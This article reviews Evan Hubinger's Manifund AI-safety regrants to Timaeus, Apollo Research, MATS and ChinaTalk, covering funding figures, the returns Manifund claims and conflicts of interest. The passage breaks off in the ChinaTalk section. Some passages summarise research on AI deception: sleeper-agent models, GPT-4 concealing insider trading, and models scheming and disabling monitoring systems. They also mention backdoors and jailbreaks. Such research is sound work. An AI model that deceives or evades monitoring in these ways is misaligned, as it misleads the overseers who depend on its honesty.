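# Evan Hubinger's grants through Manifund, 2023 onward

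## How Manifund's regranting works and what Hubinger was given to spend

Evan Hubinger is an AI alignment researcher at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. In 2023 Manifund, a US charity that runs a website where donors fund projects, gave him a budget to distribute among AI safety projects he chose. In this arrangement, which Manifund calls regranting, a donor delegates money to a person, the regrantor, who decides which projects get it. Each grant the regrantor makes is a regrant. Most funders in the field keep applications and deliberations private, but Manifund posts proposals, sums and comments, so outsiders can follow many of Hubinger's choices and see what became of the money three years on.

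Before joining Anthropic, Hubinger worked at OpenAI and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI alignment. His forum profile gives his title as Head of Alignment Stress-Testing, and Manifund described him similarly in 2026. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) calls him Anthropic's alignment science lead, which may be a newer role or a looser description. His stress-testing team, which he introduced in January 2024, looks for ways Anthropic's safety methods could fail. In *Sleeper Agents*, published the same month, he and his colleagues trained language models to deceive and found that the deception survived safety training. He also had earlier grantmaking experience, as his profile lists two sets of grant recommendations from 2021 by the Long-Term Future Fund, an older funder of AI safety work.

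### From donor to grantee

Under the process Manifund described when it launched the programme, a donor gives to Manifold for Charity, the registered non-profit behind the site. (Manifund began as the charitable arm of Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company.) The donor divides the gift among regrantors and can later raise the budget of anyone who does well. A regrantor finds a project, either by approaching someone directly or by reading proposals posted on the site, and explains the grant in writing. Manifund's staff check that the grant is legitimate, legal and consistent with the charity's mission. Once they approve it, the money goes to the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdraws it. Manifund expected most grants to take less than two weeks from the first conversation. By 2025 it said money could reach a recipient's bank account less than a week after a recommendation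 when a project needed it.

Regrantors formally only recommend grants to Manifund, a charity that can veto any grant for any reason but promises to defer strongly to the regrantor's judgement. Registered charities and individuals can receive money, for-profit companies sometimes can, and political campaigns cannot. Regrantors may fund their own projects, subject to closer scrutiny, but Manifund added in a 2025 version of the rules that they generally may not pay their own salaries. The rules do not prohibit regrantors from funding friends, colleagues or former students. The model depends on regrantors having such relationships, and the main safeguard against favouritism is disclosure.

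Regrantors make that disclosure on a short form, where they give the main points in favour of the grant, their main reservations, how they settled on the amount, and any conflicts of interest. In his Manifund entry for the independent researcher Lawrence Chan, Hubinger covered all four in a few sentences, writing only "None." for conflicts of interest. The form has no heading for what would happen to the project without the grant, although Manifund's later reviews depend largely on that question.

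### The 2023 launch and its critics

The model came from the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in late 2022. The Future Fund had distributed about $100 million in six months. When Manifund's program launched in the summer of 2023, it had 14 regrantors with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each and planned to allocate about $2 million over six months. An anonymous donor supplied $1.5 million of that, and smaller grants made up the rest. Manifund's regrantors were volunteers, whereas the Future Fund had paid its regrantors.

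Manifund argued for regranting on the grounds of speed and private knowledge. The collapse of FTX had disrupted funding and applicants were waiting a long time for answers, while one person with a budget can decide faster than a committee. An active researcher also meets promising people through their work, often before any foundation has heard of them. Jesse Richardson, who had recently joined Manifund, argued in *What makes a good "regrant"?* (2025) that a donor may know from public information that Hubinger does good work, but regranting also lets the donor draw on what Hubinger knows about other people's projects. In a fundraising post, *Regranting in 2026*, Manifund added that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because any one grantmaker knows only so many people, places and subjects.

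The regrantors' experience only partly supports the argument about private knowledge. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, Joel Becker reports that his network mattered much less than he had expected. Only one of his grants came from asking contacts for recommendations, and only one from something he would have known anyway. Hubinger's grant to the first project in developmental interpretability (the study of how structure forms inside a neural network during training) fits the argument better, because he had already mentored the applicant.

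One reader of the launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum warned that regrantors might not spend much of their money, because getting good groups to apply could be difficult. Austin Chen, who co-runs Manifund, replied that this was among his top concerns. He said regrantors had held their budgets for a few weeks and were granting more slowly than he had expected, and he hoped publicity would bring in applications. A week after the launch, Manifund counted only about $70,000 in commitments, across six large grants. It guessed that this was because regrantors were busy, write-ups took time, and funders were playing "funder chicken", each waiting for someone else to go first. In response, it organized an online evening session for writing up grants together.

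The same reader also worried about applicants' privacy, and thought some details, such as medical expenses, should stay between applicant and donor. A second reader pointed out that a public listing exposes someone with a rare name more than it does a John Smith, because an internet search for the rare name can turn up the application for years, and that this may deter some people from applying. Chen thought almost nothing should be private except dangerous technical information. He put the chance that Manifund would change course within a year at perhaps 30%, and the launch post advised people with sensitive projects to apply to other funders. This protects those applicants' privacy, but it also means the regrantors can't fund their projects.

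In the sharpest exchange, over who got budgets, an anonymous commenter objected that $50,000 had gone to Rachel Weinberg, who was building the website and was married to Chen, although she had no record as a grantmaker. Chen answered that he and Weinberg each held a budget so that they could test their own product under real conditions. Weinberg agreed that it looked bad but defended the decision. Other readers complained that the group was too concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area, which Manifund conceded. These complaints apply less to Hubinger than to the regrantors with $50,000 budgets, whom Manifund picked itself. The anonymous donor had nominated Hubinger and the others with budgets of up to $400,000.

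### Hubinger's budget

Manifund's launch post and its review of the year give a maximum for Hubinger's starting budget but no exact figure. According to the review, five large regrantors drew on a pool of $1.4 million, each with a budget of up to about $400,000. They cannot all have spent the maximum, since that would have come to about $2 million.

In August 2023 Manifund raised the budgets of Hubinger and Marcus Abramovitch, a regrantor who ran a hedge fund, by $50,000 each. It cited the "excellent regrants" both had initiated, and noted that both were approaching promising people as well as reading open applications. The increases followed a general policy. In its *OpenPhil Grant Application*, a request for money from the large funder Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), Manifund argued that bigger budgets for successful regrantors would reward good grants and shift authority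 towards people with a record of making them. But few of the projects had had time to produce results after only a few months, so the grants could be judged only by how promising they looked.

The donor had chosen people with strong credentials, who tended to have little time. Manifund concluded that even $400,000 was too little to justify much of their attention. It named Hubinger, who made nine grants to technical AI safety projects, as the one notable exception among the five.

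Hubinger did not have enough money to fund everything he wanted to. In his write-up for Chan, he said he would have funded the full request, but "I'm starting to run out of money in my Manifund pot", and he asked other funders to make up the difference. Until the last couple of weeks of 2023, a large part of the five regrantors' pool looked likely to go unspent. Then Hubinger, Adam Gleave and Dan Hendrycks sent in recommendations that used up their remaining budgets. Manifund had not planned for this and had to turn down two recommendations that it would normally have approved. It does not name the regrantors who made them. Manifund judged the late rush inefficient, since the best opportunities were unlikely to have all appeared in December, and blamed the expiry date it had set on the budgets.

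It is unclear whether Hubinger had a new budget in 2024. Manifund's *Meta Charity Funder Round 2 App*, a funding application from early that year, cites him as an example of the charity's regranting and announces a second round of $1.5 million for April, but doesn't list who would take part. Manifund credits Becker and Hubinger jointly with supporting ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, from September 2023 to August 2024. This is the best hint of later activity by Hubinger, but either of them could have made the 2024 payment.

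Hubinger was not among the first ten regrantors Manifund announced for the following cycle, in 2025. Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, a public index of the programme, lists 146 grants between April 2025 and June 2026, none of them from him. His Anthropic colleague Ethan Perez made grants in the same cycle, so working at Anthropic was no obstacle. Manifund has published no reason for Hubinger's absence, but its criteria for that year favoured people who could spare at least five hours a month. Chen, in a note to Richardson's review, had also listed a very busy regrantor as a common feature of grants that suited the programme badly.

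By 2026 Manifund wanted Hubinger back. It praised his early grants and listed him, under lab employees, among the people it would be excited to fund. Some people on this wish list had agreed to take part, and others had not yet replied. Manifund had also become more open to busy people, saying they can make great regrantors, especially if their day job brings them good opportunities.

The terms would differ from those of 2023. Manifund wrote that many of its best regrantors had worked at AI laboratories and had good judgement but little money they could freely spend. Now that this was changing, it proposed that they pay for part of their own budgets while Manifund handled the payments and legal sponsorship. The plans for the outside money varied. The wish list mentions $50,000 per person if Manifund raised $2 million, while the fundraising post suggests that the same total could give 10 to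 15 regrantors $100,000 each to start with.

Manifund also invited anyone with at least $50,000 to donate in 2026 to become a self-funded regrantor, and offered to handle grant agreements and transfers. This mainly helps people who want to support individuals or projects without charitable status, which most donor-advised funds (charitable accounts from which a donor directs gifts) will not pay directly. Regranting was originally meant to give donors the benefit of a regrantor's expert judgement. When regrantors spend only their own money, it no longer serves that purpose, and Manifund just processes the payments and keeps a public record of the grants.

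### What the public record leaves out

Manifund's index lists the month, regrantor, project and rounded sum for each grant in the cycle it covers. Regrantors sometimes explain their reasoning in comments on the project pages, and sometimes discuss the project there with the applicant. However, several contributions to the largest projects of the 2025 cycle are listed without a reason.

The more common difficulty with Hubinger's grants is that several people funded the same project. Manifund's newsletters and reviews tend to give the total and name the contributors. Its August 2023 newsletter, for example, reports $310,000 for Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and lists Hubinger, Abramovitch and Tristan Hume as joint funders without giving individual amounts. Totals also grow as more donors contribute, so two accounts of the same grant can give different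 figures and both be correct. Hubinger may also have supported Apollo for different reasons than the ones Hume gave.

The retrospective accounts also need some caution, because Manifund wrote most of them, often while raising money for the next round, and focused on grants that had turned out well. It has published some criticism of its own programme. In 2025, for example, it said it was less excited about Hubinger's grant to MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, than about grants to the people he mentored there. Still, no independent evaluator has reviewed his grants as a set.

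Manifund's pages connect Hubinger with recipients including Jesse Hoogland's developmental interpretability project, Apollo Research, MATS, ChinaTalk, and the researchers Damiano Fornasiere and Pietro Greiner, Lisa Thiergart and David Dalrymple, and Lawrence Chan.

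## The first grant for developmental interpretability

In July 2023, Jesse Hoogland, a former physicist whom Hubinger had mentored at MATS the previous winter, asked Manifund's regrantors to fund a six-month test of developmental interpretability. Hoogland and his colleagues wanted to study how a network's parts form during training, whereas most interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a finished network do. They suspected that much of a network's structure appears during phase transitions, abrupt changes that they compared to those in physics. If so, researchers could concentrate on those moments, which might make it practical to study models too large to examine piece by piece.

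### The six-month plan

In their Manifund proposal, the team planned to start with two cases where other researchers had already found structure. One was the toy model of superposition, a tiny network that has to store more features than it has dimensions. The other was the induction head, a component of language models that spots a repeated sequence and continues it. The team would then move on to a wider range of models with known circuits, groups of connected parts that carry out a particular task.

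They would look for transitions in each of these models using the loss (the network's error) and two quantities from singular learning theory (SLT), a mathematical theory of models in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour. They would sort the weights at each transition into state variables (those that change) and control variables (those that drive the change), both terms from physics. Finally, they would compare the network's mechanisms at the transition with those in the finished network. This comparison mattered most because a sudden drop in loss is of little use for interpretability unless a recognisable mechanism forms at the same time.

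The team was well qualified to work on the theory. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, had first proposed the agenda. Hoogland and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had introduced SLT to alignment researchers, and the group had run a summit that drew about 140 people online and 40 in person. The other member of the core team was Stan van Wingerden. They had applied to two other funders, Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), but had secured no funding.

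They were also confident that six months would be enough to "confirm that DevInterp is a viable research program", and gave no threshold at which they would drop it. They acknowledged one possible harm, which was that understanding how abilities form in a network might help people build more capable networks. They declined to describe how, rated the risk as quite low for the next year, and were less sure about the longer term. Their budget included a fellowship to assess the danger, but the assessment was to be confidential.

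### Why a network might change abruptly

SLT, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a reason to expect sudden changes. Suppose a network could solve its task in two ways, each corresponding to a different region of its possible weights. The theory assigns each region a free energy, approximately

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss per example in that region, and λ is the learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. The logarithm is the natural one. A Bayesian learner, which weighs every possible setting of the weights by how well it fits the data, gives most of its probability to the region with the lowest free energy.

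The first term grows in proportion to the data, while the second grows much more slowly, so a simple solution can be favored when data are scarce but not later. Suppose a simple solution has λ = 5, and a complex one has λ = 20 and a loss that is lower by 0.01. Compared with the simple solution, the complex one has a first term that is lower by 0.01n and a second term that is higher by 15 log n. At 1,000 examples, the reduction is 10 and the increase is about 104, so the simple solution is strongly favored. The two are level at about 14,400 examples. At 100,000, the reduction is 1,000 and the increase is only about 173, so the complex solution is favored. The phase transition is the learner's switch from one region to the other around the crossing point.

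The formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner as it receives more data. Real networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, and the formula doesn't guarantee that this process makes the same switches. Much of the project's early work tested whether it does.

To run such tests, the team needed to measure λ in a real network. They use a version called the local learning coefficient (LLC), which describes how the loss behaves near one particular setting of the weights. The LLC is low, and the solution counts as simple, if many small changes to the weights leave the loss almost the same, and it is high if most small changes damage performance.

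Researchers estimate the LLC by starting from the trained weights and taking many small random steps, which are pulled both towards low loss and back towards the start. They record the average loss along the way, subtract the loss at the starting point, and multiply the difference by n / log n, where n is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, an average rise of 0.01 gives an LLC of about 11. The result depends on settings such as step size, and the team has had to find new settings that work well as models get larger.

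### Who paid, and why

By August 2023 the project had raised $112,000. Rachel Weinberg, the regrantor who was building Manifund's website, had considered offering a dominance assurance contract, in which backers receive a bonus if a project fails to reach its target. She chose a simpler incentive, offering to add $1 for every $10 granted by others. Hubinger took up the offer.

Richardson puts the final sum from regrantors at $143,200 and names Hubinger as the main funder, alongside Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd, the co-director of MATS. The project page shows $144,650, and three gifts from Vincent Weisser, totaling $1,500, account for almost exactly the difference. Abramovitch gave $10,000 and Kidd gave $20,000, which leaves $113,200 for Hubinger and Weinberg. The public accounts do not divide that sum between them, but a 10% match suggests that most of it came from Hubinger.

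Abramovitch liked having a variety of approaches to interpretability, thought the researchers were good value for money, and wanted to bring Murfet into the field. He wrote "I'm not equipped to judge" about the merits of SLT. Kidd had read several of the team's posts and watched several of their talks, but did not feel he fully understood the research direction. He relied partly on his view of the people involved. Hoogland had impressed him at MATS with his research and his response to criticism, and Hubinger had endorsed that research at the time.

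Two of the four regrantors thus backed a theory they could not assess themselves. This made Hubinger's first-hand knowledge of Hoogland's work more important.

Kidd also explained most clearly why speed mattered. Hoogland and Murfet had told him they needed more money within a week to hire another research assistant, and larger funders seemed reluctant or slow. He set his grant at $20,000 because Hoogland had estimated that a single paper would cost $40,000, roughly a year of an assistant's time, and he invited other regrantors to pay the other half.

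### What the research found

The team founded a research organisation, Timaeus, and announced it in October 2023. In 2024, Timaeus reported on the first grant in a new funding request, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*. The results were encouraging but did not fully confirm the original idea.

The strongest support came from the smallest networks. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), Zhongtian Chen, Murfet and colleagues studied a version of the toy model with two hidden dimensions, where the network can arrange features like the corners of a regular polygon. When trained by gradient descent, the network tended to settle near one arrangement before moving to another with a lower loss and a higher learning coefficient. This is the order the Bayesian theory's free energy formula would suggest.

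Edmund Lau and colleagues provided a way to estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) in *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient* (2023). They checked their estimates on small models whose exact LLC is known from theory. By 2024 Timaeus had applied the method to models with hundreds of millions of parameters, though it had limited experience at that size.

Hoogland and colleagues then studied more realistic networks in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024). They trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on text and on simple regression problems. The text model had about 3 million parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. Training passed through distinct stages. In some of them the loss changed only slightly while the LLC fell substantially, a sign that the network was reorganising its computation.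 But these models did not go through the sharp transitions seen in the toy models.

In a follow-up, Liam Carroll, Hoogland and Murfet found a close parallel to the worked example above. They trained a transformer to infer a linear relationship from examples in its input. During training, it traded off a simple method with higher error against a more complex one that fitted the particular dataset better, as in the formula.

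Richardson judges the grant a success. It was meant to find out whether the agenda was viable, and he thinks it was, citing numerous papers, a conference in November 2023 and talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. He also writes that the team's key insight about phase transitions seems to have been validated. The team itself claims less. It reports that sharp transitions are confirmed only for simple models and that larger ones go through gradual stages instead. Richardson says he has low confidence in his views and does not claim to be able to judge the research as an insider would.

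Adam Gleave, who runs the research group FAR.AI and supported Timaeus' second request, was more guarded. He praised the team's speed and output, and gave it some credit for popularizing the study of training, noting that the research group EleutherAI had begun similar work. But he had not evaluated the research in depth and did not understand SLT well enough to say whether the approach could succeed. He was wary because he had seen elegant theories of neural networks disappoint before, such as the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation that turned out to explain rather little. If SLT failed too, he expected the team to notice and move on. Gleave disclosed that he advised Timaeus informally and that Hoogland worked from FAR.AI's shared office.

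The evidence fits both assessments. The funded work produced a working measurement and showed that it detects changes that don't show up in the loss, which is a good result for six months of exploratory work. It did not show that the method helps make AI systems safer, which Timaeus set out to test next.

### The second request and the later papers

In 2024 Timaeus asked for $670,000 to apply the LLC to practical safety problems over eight months. One of the four projects built on *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger and his colleagues had found that training a model against its hidden bad behaviour could teach it to hide the behaviour more precisely. They suspected that training favours simpler modifications, and Timaeus hoped to analyse that preference with the free energy formula. The other projects were to detect backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers), study jailbreaks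 that fill a prompt with examples, and build a safety test based on a model's internal workings.

Donors gave $80,680, about 12% of the request. In the closing update, posted in August 2026, Hoogland thanked Austin Chen, Gleave and the other donors but did not mention Hubinger. The team never built a backdoor detector, though other researchers succeeded with a closely related method. The team also dropped the jailbreak project, but studied related questions in *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026).

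Work on the internal safety test did not lead to its own publication, but some of the ideas went into *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, funded. The project inspired by *Sleeper Agents* produced a position paper, *You Are What You Eat* (2025), and contributed to *Patterning* (2026), on correcting biases in reward models, which score an AI system's answers during training. This suggests the research was moving towards safety applications, but more slowly and less directly than Timaeus had planned. Because Timaeus received so little of the money and changed its priorities along the way, the unfinished projects are weak evidence of whether the theory works.

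### The $160 million grant and the 53-fold return

Timaeus had less trouble raising money elsewhere. By its second request, it had secured $800,000 in total from Manifund, SFF and two other funders. In 2025 Coefficient Giving gave it two grants, of $2 million and $1.5 million. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Resolution received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest AI safety grant to date.

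Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a plan to use AI systems to speed up theoretical and experimental work on alignment. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs. The base grant includes a small regranting budget. The announcement does not mention Timaeus.

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats this history as if Timaeus had been a start-up and the regrantors its first investors. Manifund estimates that about half of Resolution's founders came from Timaeus and half from the UK AI Security Institute. To be conservative, it credits Timaeus with 20% of the new grant, or $32 million. It divides that by the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023 and gets a 53-fold return. On that basis, the regrantors' $143,000 would now be worth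 $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on regranting in total. Manifund has since repeated the figure in its appeal to donors for 2026.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends heavily on the assumed 20%. This one grant repays the whole programme only if Timaeus deserves credit for at least 13.6% of the $160 million, and the public record doesn't establish what share it deserves. The table shows how the result changes under other reasonable assumptions.

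| Assumption | Return | Value of the regrantors' $143,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus gets credit for 20% of $160 million (Manifund's case) | 53-fold | $7.6 million |
| 20% of the $108 million base only | 36-fold | $5.16 million |
| 10% of $160 million | 27-fold | $3.8 million |
| 20% of $160 million, after dilution | 27-fold | $3.9 million |

The programme almost exactly breaks even on the base grant alone. The last row adjusts the start-up comparison for dilution, which shrinks earlier investors' stakes when a company sells new shares. Manifund assumes that Timaeus would have sold the same proportion of itself every year, but does not subtract the effect on the first investors. If that proportion were 20%, the 2024, 2025 and 2026 rounds would have cut their stake by about half. Above roughly 12% a year, the grant no longer repays the programme.

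The calculation also gives the regrantors no extra credit for being first, although the case for regranting depends on the difference between the first funder and the second. It treats all the money from 2023 as a single round, so SFF, which contributed $455,000 later that year (Richardson rounds it to $500,000), gets the same 53-fold return.

Using money raised as the measure has a more basic problem. A start-up's rising share price is some evidence of its value, because investors pay more when they expect larger profits, but a charity's grants are the cost of its work. Coefficient Giving's decision shows that an experienced funder has high hopes for Resolution, but it is not yet known whether the $160 million will produce useful alignment research.

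Hoogland's own account of what the early money changed is more modest and more convincing. He told Richardson that it was the team's first research funding and let them start months earlier. Because the grant was public, other funders could see who was backing the work and why, and he is "pretty sure it played a significant role in us securing later funding". Richardson agrees that the grant let Timaeus start several months sooner and with more financial security, but concedes that the later money would probably have come anyway. If Richardson is right, the $143,200 from Hubinger and the others mainly gave Timaeus those extra months and somewhat improved the odds that it would start at all.

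## Grants to organisations: Apollo Research, MATS and ChinaTalk

Hoogland's team had no research funding when Hubinger backed it. Manifund's accounts connect him with three other organisations, two of which, Apollo Research and MATS, already had more than $1 million each from larger funders. Manifund has since advised regrantors to be wary of such cases, writing in its guidance for 2025 that good regrants are often "local, small & fast". A local grant goes to someone in the regrantor's network whom the large funders don't yet know. A small grant goes to an organisation that has raised less than about $1 million, since a richer one probably has a public record and fundraising staff. A fast grant meets a need that can't wait, such as computing time or travel.

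In a note to Richardson's review, Austin Chen listed warning signs he had noticed in grants that suited the programme badly: a sum of $100,000 or more, an established recipient with plenty of money, and a single, very busy regrantor. He allowed for exceptions, saying that a well-funded group with a good record may use an extra dollar better than a new group would, and that a regrantor is sometimes right to spend a whole budget on one bet.

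### Apollo Research

Apollo Research, which launched in London in May 2023, studies deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system with harmful aims behaves well to pass its developers' tests. In July 2023 it posted *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists* on Manifund, requesting about $600,000 to employ three more people for a year, one on evaluations (tests of what a model does), one on interpretability, and one on both. Apollo reasoned that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could pass every behavioural test, so it also wanted to examine what happens inside the model.

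Hubinger gave Apollo $100,000. He had written about both kinds of research and was especially keen on combining them, and he said his own ideal agenda for a new alignment organisation "would be pretty close to what Apollo has settled on". He had mentored one founder, Marius Hobbhahn, at MATS and had met another, Lee Sharkey, and he thought both were capable of doing the work.

He worried that Apollo might hire too quickly and that a small organisation might struggle to get access to the most advanced models. He thought the second problem would be worse if Apollo drew people away from safety jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, where they would have that access.

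Hubinger and Tristan Hume, an Anthropic colleague who was also a regrantor, agreed to give Apollo $300,000 between them. Hume paid the larger share because he preferred Apollo to his other options more strongly than Hubinger did. This avoided what Chen later called a "regrantor game of chicken" over Apollo. Apollo said it had met the same problem elsewhere, when several funders gave less, or nothing, because they assumed others would cover the gap.

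The first four entries in Apollo's Manifund account are $200,000, $100,000, $9,999 and $250. Hubinger identifies the $100,000 as his in his note, so the $200,000 is Hume's. The $9,999 is probably from Marcus Abramovitch, the only other regrantor Manifund named. The four entries total $310,249, which was Manifund's largest grant at the time.

Later gifts raised the total to $325,409 by the end of 2023 and $339,409 overall. Manifund now credits the three regrantors with $335,000 between August and December 2023, which matches neither figure. The three original regrants and two later gifts, $15,000 from that winter and $10,000 from about a year later, add up to $334,999, so Manifund may have misdated a later gift. The account does not list the later donors' names, and Hubinger could be one of them.

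Hume's reasons overlapped with Hubinger's. He said Hobbhahn and Sharkey had published work that contributed significantly to Anthropic's research on dictionary learning, a method for separating the concepts that a network represents. He also thought that evaluations suited an outside group because they need little computing power, and that a London office could hire people who would struggle to get a US visa.

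Abramovitch admired the team but found it expensive per person, and he couldn't see why the large funders didn't pay for everything. Apollo replied that it budgeted about $200,000 per employee, including computing and office costs, and that starting salaries alone were higher than that for many technical jobs at safety organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area.

Most of Apollo's funding came from large funders. Open Philanthropy awarded it $1,535,480 in June 2023 (grant page, *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*, 2023), about five times what the regrantors gave and 15 times Hubinger's share. Apollo also had roughly $500,000 from SFF and less than $200,000 from others. Chen asked whether Manifund should leave such a popular group to the big funders and put its money into newer projects. Apollo answered that it could pay its existing staff for about a year but could not hire the people it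 was ready to take on.

The regrantors' $310,000 was about 12% of Apollo's early funding. At $200,000 per person, it paid for one and a half researchers for a year, half as many as Apollo had requested.

### What Apollo did next

In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (2023), Apollo researchers Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 manage a simulated stock portfolio and gave it an insider tip. GPT-4 often traded on the tip and then hid the real reason for the trade from its manager.

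For *Frontier Models Are Capable of In-Context Scheming* (2024), Alexander Meinke and colleagues gave six models goals that conflicted with their developers' goals. Five of the models schemed in at least one test, for example by disabling a monitoring system. After scheming, OpenAI's o1 kept up the deception in its answers to more than 85% of follow-up questions. Many of the prompts told the models to pursue their goal at all costs, so the tests are better evidence of what models can do than of what they usually do.

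Apollo then worked with OpenAI to reduce the behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025) cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. Some of the improvement may have come from the model detecting more often that it was being tested.

Hubinger's worry about access turned out to be unfounded. In its 18-month update, Apollo Research (2024) reported that it was testing models for frontier companies before release and advising them on their safety frameworks. By the end of 2025, Apollo was hiring an engineer to test the major laboratories' models every couple of weeks. His worry about growth is harder to judge, but nothing in Apollo's later record suggests that it overextended itself. Apollo launched with eight people, expected to have 15 to 30 by June 2024 if it had the money, and had about 40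 by 2026. It had argued in 2023 that it was short of people to run experiments, not of ideas, and that it could always pause hiring.

Manifund estimates a tenfold return on the grant, using the same start-up comparison it used for Timaeus. It supposes that Apollo raised about $20 million in 2026 as a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a social purpose as well as profit. Manifund calls the $20 million its own estimate and doesn't explain how it calculated the return, but the sum is ten times the $2 million that Apollo received from Open Philanthropy and SFF. Including the smaller donors and the regrantors raises early funding to about $2.5 million and lowers the return to eightfold. With that larger base, the return would be fourfold if Apollo raised only $10 million.

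A company's investors also expect profits, so their money partly reflects what they think Apollo can sell. Abramovitch had hoped Apollo would become a non-profit instead of selling audits, although Apollo had said in its request that it planned to become a company within a year. The return also doesn't account for what would have happened without the regrantors. Apollo would have existed anyway, with the same founders and enough money for a year, and would probably have hired one or two people a little later. Manifund calls the grant less exciting than some of its others because it came after the first $2 million.

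### MATS

Hobbhahn and Hoogland had both worked with Hubinger at MATS, and he also gave money to the programme. Manifund confirms this grant but does not give the amount, the date or Hubinger's reasons. Ryan Kidd's Manifund account lists the programme's donations without donors' names. They included $150,000, $17,533 and $14,000 in the winter of 2023–24, and $80,000 later in 2024. Hubinger's grant may be any of these.

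The donations from that winter total $190,178. Kidd reported on the programme's project page, *MATS Funding*, that Manifund's donors had paid for 8.5 extra scholars at $22,400 each, or $190,400. He later put the number of extra scholars at about 11.

Manifund would have preferred grants to Hubinger's own mentees, because they had less money and were less well known. Large funders certainly knew about MATS, as Open Philanthropy had recommended $1,538,000 for its third cohort alone. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher and MATS mentor, praised the programme but made only a token donation in a separate Manifund funding round. He thought the round was a poor fit for such a large project.

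Nanda later followed Manifund's recommendation by paying two of his MATS scholars for two months each to finish a paper on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated data. The main programme was not funding them at the time. According to Manifund, another regrantor, Leopold Aschenbrenner, gave $200,000 for projects by MATS scholars within days of hearing that they were short of computing power, and doubled it two months later after seeing their progress. In both cases the regrantor or a trusted colleague knew the scholars' work and could see an immediate need.

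Still, funding the programme is defensible. Open Philanthropy had covered a year of MATS's running costs but not another cohort, so each additional donation went towards places for scholars. MATS had plenty of good candidates, with 1,220 people applying for summer 2024 and 3–5% of them expected to be accepted. A mentor also has private knowledge of only the few people he has taught, and a larger cohort can find researchers whom Hubinger would never have met.

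In a later fundraising appeal, Kidd said that 80% of pre-2025 participants now work on AI safety and that 10% had founded organisations or teams in the field. At those rates, 11 extra scholars would mean about nine people working on AI safety and one founder. This probably overstates the effect, since the last people admitted may be weaker than average and some would have entered the field without MATS. Larger funders might also have paid for them. MATS announced in 2024 that it no longer needed money for its summer cohort, so it could apparently fill at least some of its funding gaps. Manifund's objection is therefore fair, but it depends on Hubinger having had mentees who needed the money and couldn't get it elsewhere, and the best-known candidate, Hoogland, already had a grant from him.

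### Conflicts of interest

The only conflict of interest Hubinger declared for Apollo was that he had mentored Hobbhahn; he did not list his job at Anthropic. Hume mentioned Anthropic's research in his comment on Apollo but declared no conflict there, though both men's public Manifund profiles showed their employer.

Even so, they should have declared it. Apollo's request included plans to test models at the major AI companies, so two Anthropic employees were directing $300,000 to an organisation that might one day evaluate their employer's models. The money came from an outside donor and made up a small part of Apollo's income, and there is no sign that it bought favourable treatment. In 2025 Apollo advised against releasing an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often, and Anthropic published that advice. Apollo relies on AI companies for access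 to their models, which threatens its independence more than these grants did.

The MATS grant raises a concern because Hubinger was funding a programme he took part in. MATS tells mentors that its scholars often make good research assistants and future employees, so a larger programme can help the mentors' own work. Richardson raises a related objection to a bigger grant, $250,000 from the regrantor Dan Hendrycks to a publishing platform run by his own organisation, the Center for AI Safety. Richardson argues that a donor who admires an organisation can give to it directly, without a regrantor's judgement. Hendrycks disputed the choice of example, saying the platform was only weeks old. The objection applies less strongly to Hubinger, who didn't run MATS, but he also needed little private knowledge to give to it.

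Grants to mentees, which Manifund prefers, create a closer conflict of interest. Nanda acknowledged this when he funded his two scholars, but said he did not profit and was pickier about whom he mentored than whom he funded. That is a sensible defence of the individual grants, but it doesn't help a good researcher who has never met a regrantor.

Founders of funded organisations have also tended to become regrantors or candidates for the role. Hobbhahn became a regrantor in 2025, and Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* lists Hoogland and ChinaTalk's founder, Jordan Schneider. Manifund considers this an advantage, because successful founders tend to recognise others and know promising people. It also means that an early grant can influence who chooses later ones.

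### ChinaTalk

ChinaTalk, Schneider's newsletter and podcast, was much closer to the kind of project Manifund now recommends. In 2023 it had about 26,000 subscribers and a budget of $35,000 a year, and Schneider ran it part-time while supporting himself through consulting. In his proposal, *Support for Deep Coverage of China and AI*, he asked for $150,000 so that he could work on ChinaTalk full-time and hire a fellow for $85,000 to cover AI in China, with an emphasis on safety. He believed the fellow would be the only researcher in the English-speaking world working solely on that subject.

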